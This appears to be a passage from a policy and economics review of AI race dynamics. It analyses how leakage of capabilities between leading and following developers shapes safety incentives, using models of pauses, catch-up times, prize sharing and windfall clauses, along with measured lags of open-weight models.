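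A few signs suggest that leaders sometimes choose safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also postponed training. Its next model is delayed by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field. A lab that builds a lead to use it for safety later may therefore shorten the time everyone has for safety research.

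*Against racing to AGI* develops this objection. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them. Security against theft mostly avoids this problem, since it preserves a lead without speeding anyone up. The objection applies more strongly to the broader plan of racing to gain a lead and then slowing down.

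*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. Its 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

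In the planned tests, people played unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter after a round in which both players had played safe. This is consistent with the security argument, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. The estimate also changed sign if the player had just made an unsafe choice. The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor than the lead. No capability leaked in the game, and setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence for the gap effect.

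The effect of a shorter lead also depends on how the leader weighs a disaster against defeat. Roussel and colleagues describe a region of their model in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Leakage makes the frontrunner less confident of winning, and because states in this model either pause or race, a small additional leak can end the pause. By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would need a very long lead before they put safety first.

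Developers that slow down together could gain time for safety work without using up anyone's lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without the United States losing its position. A leader that slows down alone gives up some of its lead, which may already be shrinking each month, as in Gan's model.

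### Do the payoffs stay fixed?

Leakage may also lower enmity, which the gap effect treats as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if states can steal the best models, no developer is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others, so there is less to gain from racing. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, a country that races while its rival holds back initially gets 4, and each country gets 3 if both hold back. The paper then lowers the 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain, so racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that holds back. In the basic model, a smaller advantage for the winner means lower enmity (*e*), which offsets some of the safety lost through the narrower gap.

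Aschenbrenner expects theft to make the race more desperate. He thinks even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, so two countries that were suddenly level would both rush to get one. *Against racing to AGI* calls it plausible that domination would require a much larger lead, of many capability levels instead of one. If small leads are decisive, the payoffs stay roughly fixed and the gap effect applies in full. If domination requires a large lead, a theft that brings the follower close also removes much of what the two were competing for.

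## Leakage over time: how long a leader can slow down or pause

The basic race model leaves out time, but a real developer would get much of its extra safety by slowing down or pausing while its researchers study the systems they already have. How long it can do this depends on how fast the follower is catching up. Leakage complicates this, because a leader that stops making discoveries also stops producing new things to leak. Gan models this situation in "Agreements Have a Clock", with two countries as the developers.

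### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The model rests on one equation for the follower:

follower's speed = a + δ × remaining gap.

Here a is the speed of its own research, and the rest is leakage.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G. From then on, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. As the gap shrinks, less leaks, so the follower slows down. Its speed starts at a + δG and has dropped to a by the time it draws level, when nothing remains to leak. Every unit of gap that closes takes δ off the follower's speed, which means that the speed decays at the constant rate δ. The catch-up time T is how long this decay takes to get from a + δG down to a:

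**T = ln(1 + u)/δ**, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u compares leakage with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

The raw lead, G/(a + δG), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept up its initial speed, and it is shorter than T. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, the raw lead is also how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Dividing T by the raw lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is 1 when nothing leaks and rises with u, so the more a follower depends on leakage, the longer a halted leader stays ahead relative to its raw lead.

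Gan takes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, and leakage accounts for u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts. If we measure capability in months of the leader's earlier progress, the gap starts at 6. The follower moves at 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from leakage, so δ is 0.8/6, or about 13% a month. The formula gives the following path.

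| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed | Share of progress from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

Almost a third of the gap remains after six months, by which time a follower at constant speed would have caught up. Closing the last third of the gap takes as long as closing the first two thirds.

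The same formula shows how a sudden theft compares with steady leakage. If spies stole enough to close half the gap on the day of the halt, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8. The leader loses only four months because that half of the gap would have closed within four months anyway.

Both of Gan's starting numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to China getting much of its progress from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The 80% therefore depends heavily on these two judgments. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a raw lead of four months would put leakage at 94% of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight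 months would put it at 58%.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

When the gap is tiny, almost nothing leaks, so the follower moves only slightly faster than a, its speed without leakage. It therefore never overtakes a leader that slows to a steady speed v of at least a. If v is below a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead but have less time to pause later. At a steady speed v above the follower's own speed a, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. If the leader in the example drops to half speed, the gap shrinks from 6 towards 2.2. If it later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. If the leader instead drops to a tenth of its original speed, which is below the follower's own speed of 0.2, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

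In Gan's full model, speeds change over time because computing power doubles every six months and AI itself speeds up research. The model starts with an AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed. Fitting this model to the same lead and catch-up time gives Gan's leakage rate of 10.6% a month, and leakage supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

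The overtaking rule allows a drastic slowdown. A leader at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research, but it needs only about 0.86% to stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower's research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace (at the same date and capability), and in this model research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. But a leader this close to the limit takes almost four years to finish, and by the end it has no time left to respond to anything. Its slowness also gives the follower time to build dangerous systems. Gan compares two slow leaders that each put 25% of their computing power into safety. The one that uses 0.85% for capability research faces a 67% chance of a global catastrophe, nearly all of it from the follower's systems, while the one that uses 5% faces a 41% chance.

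A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win. Gan considers a case in which the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes after 12 months, but the leader finishes first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front, and the leader restarts with three years of extra computing power. Treating 12 months as the limit of a safe pause therefore assumes that even a temporary lead for the follower is dangerous, as it would be if the follower could do something decisive with it before either side finished.

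### What less leakage would be worth

Risk in the full model builds up month by month. Some of it comes from using systems of a given capability, and some from each step to a more capable one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on. The chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, and 29% if the leader first pauses for 12 months and puts the computing power into safety research.

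Gan then changes the follower and asks how much longer the leader could pause.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Catastrophe risk, 12-month pause | Catastrophe risk, longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Leakage rate δ halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving δ lowers the risk by 11.2 percentage points. Of these, 4.4 are a direct effect of the follower having less advanced systems, which appears even if the leader still pauses for only 12 months. The other 6.9 come from the leader pausing about three months longer (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). This second part is the gap effect again, measured in months instead of safety levels. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the leader using the extra time for safety.

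The table compares a 50% cut in leakage from better security with a 25% cut in the follower's own research from restrictions such as chip controls, so security's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better policy. Under the steady-speed formula, small cuts of equal proportion have the same effect, and cutting either the leakage rate or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Gan also leaves out what each policy would cost and whether it would work.

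### When to slow down

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early. It argues that each month close to superintelligence is riskier but also more useful, because researchers then have smarter AIs to help with safety. Its preferred regulation would therefore limit how much risk each company may take per month, which would allow fast progress early on and force caution later.

Gan tests a policy of this kind, a ceiling on monthly risk. The ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if only the leader's own systems are counted, but it raises the global chance from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing alongside. This is because the leader spends its extra months at high capability, when there is the most to copy, and the follower can build systems about as powerful as the leader's with less safety knowledge. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals, which lets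 companies use only older models for AI research, has a milder form of the same problem and raises the global chance to 87%.

The AI Futures Project partly anticipated this, acknowledging that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, extra time at lower capability levels might be better because rivals would have less to steal. It also suggests that a leader could slow down now while rushing to improve its security. Racing ahead with poor security might let rivals obtain very capable models as soon as they exist, so slowing down first could give the leader a larger lead when it matters most. Gan's model can't represent this strategy because its leakage rate is constant.

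### The same lag with a different follower

Less leakage gave the leader more time in every case so far, but it seems to give the leader less time in another of Gan's comparisons. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it relies mostly on leakage, but only six if it relies entirely on its own research.

The two comparisons hold different things fixed. When Gan halves δ, the follower is the same country with the same researchers, but it receives less from the leader. In the comparison that holds the lag at six months, reducing leakage would make the follower fall further behind, so Gan raises the follower's own research speed until it keeps pace again, which makes it a much stronger competitor. The steady-speed formula shows both cases, with speeds again measured against the leader's earlier pace.

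| Follower | Own research | Leakage at the halt | Catch-up time, steady speeds | Catch-up time, Gan's full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on leakage | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Same follower, δ halved | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16 months | 14.9 months |
| Stronger follower, no leakage | 1.0 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |

Without any leakage, the weaker follower would need about 30 months at steady speed. A leader would like its follower to depend on leakage and the leakage to stop.

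The difference matters even more when both countries agree to pause. The gap then stays the same, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes work catches up faster the later it starts. For a follower that relies on leakage, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. For one that relies on its own research, it falls from 6 months to 3.3 and then 1.7. The other country has to detect the cheating and react within the catch-up time.

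Gan combines these times with a simple game in which monitoring costs money and each country is tempted to cheat. With the payoffs in the main example, an agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. That condition holds until month 18.9 with the leakage-dependent follower and never holds with the self-reliant one. The month 18.9 cutoff deserves little weight, because Gan had no evidence for some of the payoffs and halving the cost of monitoring moves the cutoff to month 31.8. The more reliable conclusion is that, for the same visible lag, a pause is easier to police when the follower can't do much research by itself.

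### When the danger ends

All the risk figures above assume that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes, which Gan calls first-arrival closure. This would make sense if the winner used its AI to protect everyone from the loser's. The basic race model has a similar assumption, since its losers never deploy anything. Gan says explicitly that first-arrival closure is an assumption and doesn't follow from the rest of the model.

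The alternative, independent closure, lets each country's systems remain dangerous until that country has finished too. The change is dramatic.

| Scenario | Risk if the first finish ends all danger | Risk if each country must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A pause by the leader does little under the second rule because it makes only the leader's systems much safer. After the leader finishes, the follower still has to go through the most capable and dangerous stage. In the main scenario, the follower gains safety knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate. If it learned at the full rate, the risk would fall from 94% to 62%, still more than twice the risk under the first rule.

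Gan calculated the 11.2-point gain from halving leakage only under first-arrival closure. The gain may differ if the follower's systems stay dangerous, because slower leakage then delays the follower's most dangerous stage without removing it.

### What Gan assumes about the follower

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18-month period and the 75% risk at full speed come from an example in which the AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain and gave concrete numbers for illustration. Some results are more sensitive to these inputs than others. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader can still pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes, but the best such pause leaves a 49% risk of catastrophe instead of 29%.

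The most important assumption for leakage is that the follower always runs at full speed. Its speed doesn't depend on the value of winning, so the model leaves out the prize effect, and the 11.2 points measure only leakage's effect through the gap. (Gan lets the prize influence speed in a companion paper on competing labs.) The follower also can't respond to a pause by investing more, because computing power grows on a fixed schedule.

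Gan's formula also assumes that leakage is proportional to the gap. This seems reasonable for published ideas and distillation, where followers probably copy the easiest things first. It fits less well if the follower can steal a complete system, or if the last part of the leader's knowledge is tacit and hardly leaks. In the second case, the follower would slow down even more as it caught up, and a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than the formula implies.

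### How the assumed lag compares with measurements

The best public data compare open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index in May 2026 and found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

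Lags on particular skills are often longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-to-seven-month estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) combines two kinds of test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, specific hacking tasks but nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

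Gan's six-month lag is therefore in the right range, though about twice the latest figure for general capability. If leakage still supplied 80% of the follower's progress, a three-month lag would mean a catch-up time of about six months, half the catch-up time Gan assumes.

But these figures measure something slightly different from the lead in the model. Amazon's open model is American, so the gap between open and closed models isn't the gap between two countries. The figures also leave out private models, as Raschka points out. Release dates add noise too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a similar pattern in earlier years, when the open model Mixtral gained on GPT-4 before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o pulled ahead again.

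Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not be enough to work out the leakage rate. A follower that stays six months behind must be progressing as fast as the leader, but any mixture of research and copying could produce that speed. At steady speeds, a six-month lag is compatible with any δ from zero to almost 17% a month. Depending on δ, the follower could take six months or several years to catch up after the leader halts.

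Data on computing power narrow this down a little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so much less to spend would struggle to stay a few months behind through their own research alone, unless that research was far more efficient, so leakage plausibly plays a large role. That role may still be smaller than in Gan's scenario, where the follower's own research is equivalent to using just 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and equally productive researchers would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's pace. Gan's results for similar followers six months behind suggest a catch-up time of eight to nine months.

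Better evidence would come from watching a follower after a change in what it can get from the leader, such as when a leading lab blocks distillation or stops releasing models. If the follower slowed sharply, most of its progress had come from leakage. If it kept nearly the same pace, a leader planning a long pause would have less time than Gan's 12 months.

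## How a smaller prize weakens the reason to race

The prize effect is that developers have less reason to take risks to win if the winner's advantage will soon pass to its rivals or disappear. In "Agreements Have a Clock", by contrast, the follower runs at full speed however little it would gain by winning. To isolate the prize effect, we assume that the capability gap Δ stays the same, that all leakage happens after the race, and that both developers expect this leakage when they choose their safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not study this case, so the first formulas below extend their model.

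### What losing is worth compared with winning

Let a safe win be worth w, a safe loss l and a disaster 0. The follower faces the same choice as in the basic model, but with these payoffs. It gains by undercutting a leader with safety s only if

w(s − Δ) > l × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/(1 − l/w).

The most safety that the leader can sustain is therefore

**s = min(1, Δ/(1 − l/w))**.

The term 1 − l/w plays the same role as enmity in the basic model, so we can call it the effective enmity. It depends only on the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's. If both payoffs fell by half, the leader would choose the same level of safety, because the gain from winning and the loss from a disaster would both halve.

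In the running example, with Δ = 0.4 and e = 0.8, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0.2, so the winner's advantage is 0.8. If half of that advantage leaks after the race, the effect on safety depends on where the leaked half goes.

The leader's capability may spread to the loser without making the winner worse off, as when a second country learns to make the same new medicines. In that case, the loser's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 1.

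If customers instead switch to an imitator, the amount the winner gives up goes to the loser. Both end up with 0.6, so neither has a reason to race, and the leader again takes full precautions.

Imitators might also force prices down so far that the winner loses half its advantage and gets 0.6, while the loser still gets 0.2. Effective enmity is then 0.67, and the leader's safety rises only to 0.6. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but the developers don't take that benefit into account.

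The table gives the general formulas for a leaked share β and applies them to the running example.

| What happens to the leaked share | Effective enmity | Leader's safety, β = 0.25 | Leader's safety, β = 0.5 | β needed for full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loser gains it and the winner keeps it too | (1 − β)e | 0.67 | 1 | 50% |
| It passes from the winner to the loser | e(1 − 2β)/(1 − βe) | 0.80 | 1 | 31% |
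| The winner loses it and nobody gains it | e(1 − β)/(1 − βe) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 83% |

Destroying part of the prize has no effect when e = 1, because the loser then gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe, and so has nothing to protect by holding back. Halving the winner's payoff halves the value of every outcome the follower cares about and leaves its best choice the same. Passing part of the prize to the loser still lowers effective enmity in this case, to 0.67 when β = 0.25. If more than half of the advantage passes to the loser, losing is better than winning, and each developer would rather wait for the other.

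A smaller prize can even make the race more dangerous. Suppose a third company's cheap copies reduce both payoffs by 0.1, the winner's from 1 to 0.9 and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.1. Losing is now worth a ninth as much as winning, down from a fifth, so effective enmity rises to 0.89 and the leader's safety falls to 0.45. To predict the prize effect, we therefore need to know how leakage affects both the loser and the winner.

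The same ratio matters when luck affects who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version with decisiveness m = 5, the running example starts with a 39% risk of disaster. If half of the winner's advantage reaches the loser at no cost to the winner, the risk falls to 3%. If that half disappears instead of reaching the loser, the risk falls only to 27%.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post on which Nuño Sempere collaborated, derives a more general rule for two developers whose chances of winning change smoothly. A developer should move resources from safety to speed only if

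(proportional fall in its chance of a safe result) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < proportional loss if the rival wins.

For example, suppose a cut in the safety budget makes a developer's AI 5% less likely to be safe and the developer 10% more likely to win. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, and the cut benefits the developer only if that ratio is smaller than the fraction of the prize's value it loses when a rival wins instead. If a rival's win is worth a fifth as much to the developer as its own, that fraction is 0.8, so the developer gains from the cut. If leakage makes a rival's win worth three fifths as much, the fraction is 0.4, so the cut leaves the developer worse off.

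The right side also includes the rival's own safety, because a share in the winner's success is worth little to a developer that expects the winner to cause a disaster. If the rival is only half as likely to build a safe AI, three fifths becomes three tenths, the right side is 0.7, and the developer makes the cut after all.

### Promising to share the prize

Developers could also agree to share the prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

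In their version, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. The effect depends on what the companies think of the causes that receive it. Write c for how bad a company considers a donation compared with keeping the money, on a scale where 0 means equally good and 1 means as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τc).

If c = 0, this equals (1 − τ)e, the same as when leakage helps the loser without reducing the winner's payoff. If c = e, the companies value the donation no more than a rival's win, and the formula is the same as when nobody gains that share of the prize. The clause therefore improves safety most when the companies care about the causes.

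Bova and colleagues first suppose that companies sign before anyone knows who will lead. With two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, both are better off pledging the entire windfall as long as c is no more than about 0.4. A full pledge removes any reason to race, so everyone takes full precautions and each company gets 1 − c for certain. Without the clause, a company expects a payoff of only about 0.58, because it might lose or the winner might cause a disaster.

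Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. At e = 0.8, the same formulas give a highest acceptable c of 0.61, up from about 0.4. More competitors or a smaller μ also raise it, sometimes so far that a company would sign even if it preferred a rival winning to the money going to those causes.

If the companies already know who is ahead, the leader prefers the smallest pledge that makes full safety possible. In the running example, where the leader's safety starts at 0.5, that pledge is half the prize if c = 0 and 62.5% if c = 0.4. At c = 0.4, the pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. At c = 0.8, the leader would have to pledge 83%, which would lower its payoff to 0.33, so it would refuse. A leader that would be fully safe without a pledge gains nothing by signing at any c.

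These results also suggest that companies would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause once they learned their positions, although the winner would like to weaken it. But the clause has two practical problems. Bova and colleagues assume that it takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to enforce it.

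Leakage avoids both problems, because it can take away part of the prize without the winner's consent. It can also impose losses that no leader would accept voluntarily, such as the 83% loss in the example. But nobody chooses who benefits from leakage. A clause can direct the money to causes that all the companies value, while a price war may leave the losing developer no better off.

### When both developers are ready to deploy

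Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the end of a race, when two developers could both deploy their AI and each has to decide whether to go first. Deployment costs I. With probability p the AI is safe and worth V, of which the second developer gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each developer D. The payoffs are

first to deploy: p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I,

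second: pSV − (1 − p)D.

The expected cost of a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever

V > I/(p(1 − 2S)).

The size of D doesn't affect this threshold. Suppose p = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 10, and the winner takes everything. Each developer wants to go first once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". For the two developers together, deployment is worthwhile only if V exceeds 6.25.

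Sharing the prize raises the threshold, and an equal split (S = 0.5) removes the reason to go first. Tan also calculates the share needed to make developers wait until deployment benefits them jointly:

S = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D).

With the numbers above, this is 40%, and it gets closer to half the worse the disaster is. The prize therefore has to be shared almost equally when haste is most dangerous.

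The disaster cost cancels out because Tan assumes that the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower can win only by making its AI less safe, so it takes the extra danger into account. Tan's result fits best when both developers have done safety work to the same standard and one would rather wait and do more.

### When labs choose how fast to go

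Developers can also respond to a smaller prize by slowing down. In "Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI" (November 2026), Gan models three competing labs that each put a fixed 5% of their computing power into safety research. Each lab chooses its speed by splitting the rest between capability research and serving customers. Going more slowly gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability.

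A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but being first doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab also has a business that keeps its value if the lab loses, and the prize makes up half the total value at stake. A catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy everything for all of them.

Gan then works out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Danger here means the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The answer, the racing hurdle, is

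**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of the total value. In the main scenario N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by waiting a month while the others carry on. Receiving its earnings a month later reduces their value by r, or 0.25%. The lab also becomes about 1.7 percentage points less likely to win the prize, which reduces its expected earnings by another κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5%. The total loss is 2.75%.

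In return, the lab's own systems become less dangerous. But they account for only a third of the industry's danger, so the lab gets a third of the benefit it would get if all three labs waited. It agrees to wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least 8.25%, which is three times 2.75%.

If the labs chose one pace together, none would lose ground by slowing down, and each would benefit from the others' delay as well as its own. The hurdle would then be r, or 0.25%. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

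| What the labs do | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the full prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with π cut from 0.5 to 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Choose separately, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Choose one pace together | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

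The row with π = 0.25 is the closest to prize leakage. It shows the case where half of the prize spreads equally among the three labs, whoever wins. If half of the prize disappeared instead, π would fall only to a third, because the total value would shrink too. The hurdle would be 5.75%, and Gan's results for similar hurdles imply a risk between 53% and 66%. As in the basic model, destroying the prize helps less than sharing it. If the labs had no business apart from the prize, destroying half of it would not change their speed, because π would stay at 1.

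Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and chooses κ to produce that result, rather than measuring how strongly real labs respond to the prize. The fall from 75% to 12% therefore shows how much of the assumed speed must come from the contest, given the model's other numbers. It is not an estimate of what would happen if real prizes leaked.

The contest's importance also depends on what else changes. If each lab took full account of the danger it created for the others but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, which is most of the reduction the agreed pace would achieve. In a scenario where racing carries a 25% risk, the agreed pace lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less of the reduction.

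Gan holds safety effort fixed, but the risk at a given level of safety effort also depends on how fast labs advance. If a regulator made every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 54%. With the same safety effort and an agreed pace, the risk would be 4%.

### Publishing every finding at once

Immediate publication goes further than spreading the prize because it removes the contest. In Gan's Proposition 3, all three labs publish all their capability findings as soon as they have them, so they work from the same frontier. A discovery at one lab then brings every lab's finish forward by the same amount, so no lab can improve its chance of winning by working faster. This also prevents the gap effect, even though the leader has lost its lead.

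Publication also makes each lab weigh the whole industry's danger against the loss from delay, because a lab that slows down then slows all three. If findings were private, its restraint would make only its own systems safer. The hurdle falls to r, the same as if the labs had agreed on a pace, and the risk falls to 6%, compared with 12% if only the contest were removed.

In practice, release delays, private research and access by foreign rivals would all weaken this result. Delays and private research would bring back some of the competition for the prize. For example, a lab with a six-month head start over two equal rivals would win the prize 44% of the time instead of 33%. Gan presents the result as a benchmark and does not suggest that labs would publish without enforcement.

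Delays can also undermine restraint by hiding what a firm has achieved. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can sustain a slowdown because each sees the other's progress and can respond. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for longer, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break the slowdown.

Each firm in that model earns profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. When the risk of disaster is low enough, both firms still race. Similarly, according to a comment on the 2018 forum post, most of the pressure comes from the money and power that each slightly stronger AI brings along the way. If so, sharing the final prize would remove only part of the reason to race. To weaken the rest, leakage would also have to reduce the profit from each new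 model.

### Leads that do not last

The prize effect has a counterpart in policy debates. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should reduce safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that reducing oversight makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and finishing first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

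Leakage most directly affects whether a lead lasts. According to Abiri, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and its companies attracted about twelve times as much private investment. A country that cut oversight to get ahead would therefore accept lasting risks for an advantage of a few months.

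Abiri attributes the convergence partly to open models, security breaches and researchers changing jobs, all of which can leak capability. Falling costs also play a large part. The price of getting answers from a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, and rivals can use cheaper computing to reproduce a result through their own research. Although this isn't leakage, it ends the winner's advantage just as effectively, so it has much the same effect on the prize.

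The figures are better evidence that leads are short than that they are vanishing. Test scores converge as the best models approach the maximum, even if one model is still more capable. The figures also stop in February 2025, and by November 2025 the American lead had grown again on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More recent comparisons of open and closed models still show lags of roughly three to seven months, depending on the skill.

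The main objection is that a lead of a few months may be enough to secure a permanent advantage. If so, a short lead is worth almost as much as a long one, whereas it is worth little if the winner needs years of superiority to profit from it. Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead in superintelligence would be enough. Tan assumes, without deriving it, that the first AGI (an AI that can do all human cognitive work) would give its owner lasting dominance, and therefore sets the second developer's share close to zero. Abiri accepts that sacrificing oversight might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence.

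To add this possibility to the basic model, suppose developers believe that a short lead has probability q of being decisive. If it isn't, the loser eventually gets the full advantage too, without the winner losing anything. Effective enmity is then qe, and in the running example the leader's safety is 0.5/q, up to a maximum of 1. If q is 0.8, its safety is about 0.63. If q is 0.5 or less, it takes full precautions. The prize effect can work even if developers aren't sure that leads are short-lived, but it weakens quickly if they think a decisive win is likely.

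Abiri answers several arguments for racing to build AGI, including the argument that democracies should build it before authoritarian states do so that it reflects democratic values. Abiri replies that a country that won without strong safeguards would soon lose control of the technology, because rivals could obtain the system and modify it. This reply is convincing if copying happens faster than the winner can act on its lead, but less so if the winner could first use the AI to block the theft or disable its rivals' projects.

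Another argument is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one. Abiri points to nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, where early regulation gave the countries that complied a lasting advantage. But none of these technologies could speed up its own development, so they are weak evidence about this danger. Benchmark gaps between chatbots are weak evidence too, since they show how fast followers caught up before AI did much of the research.

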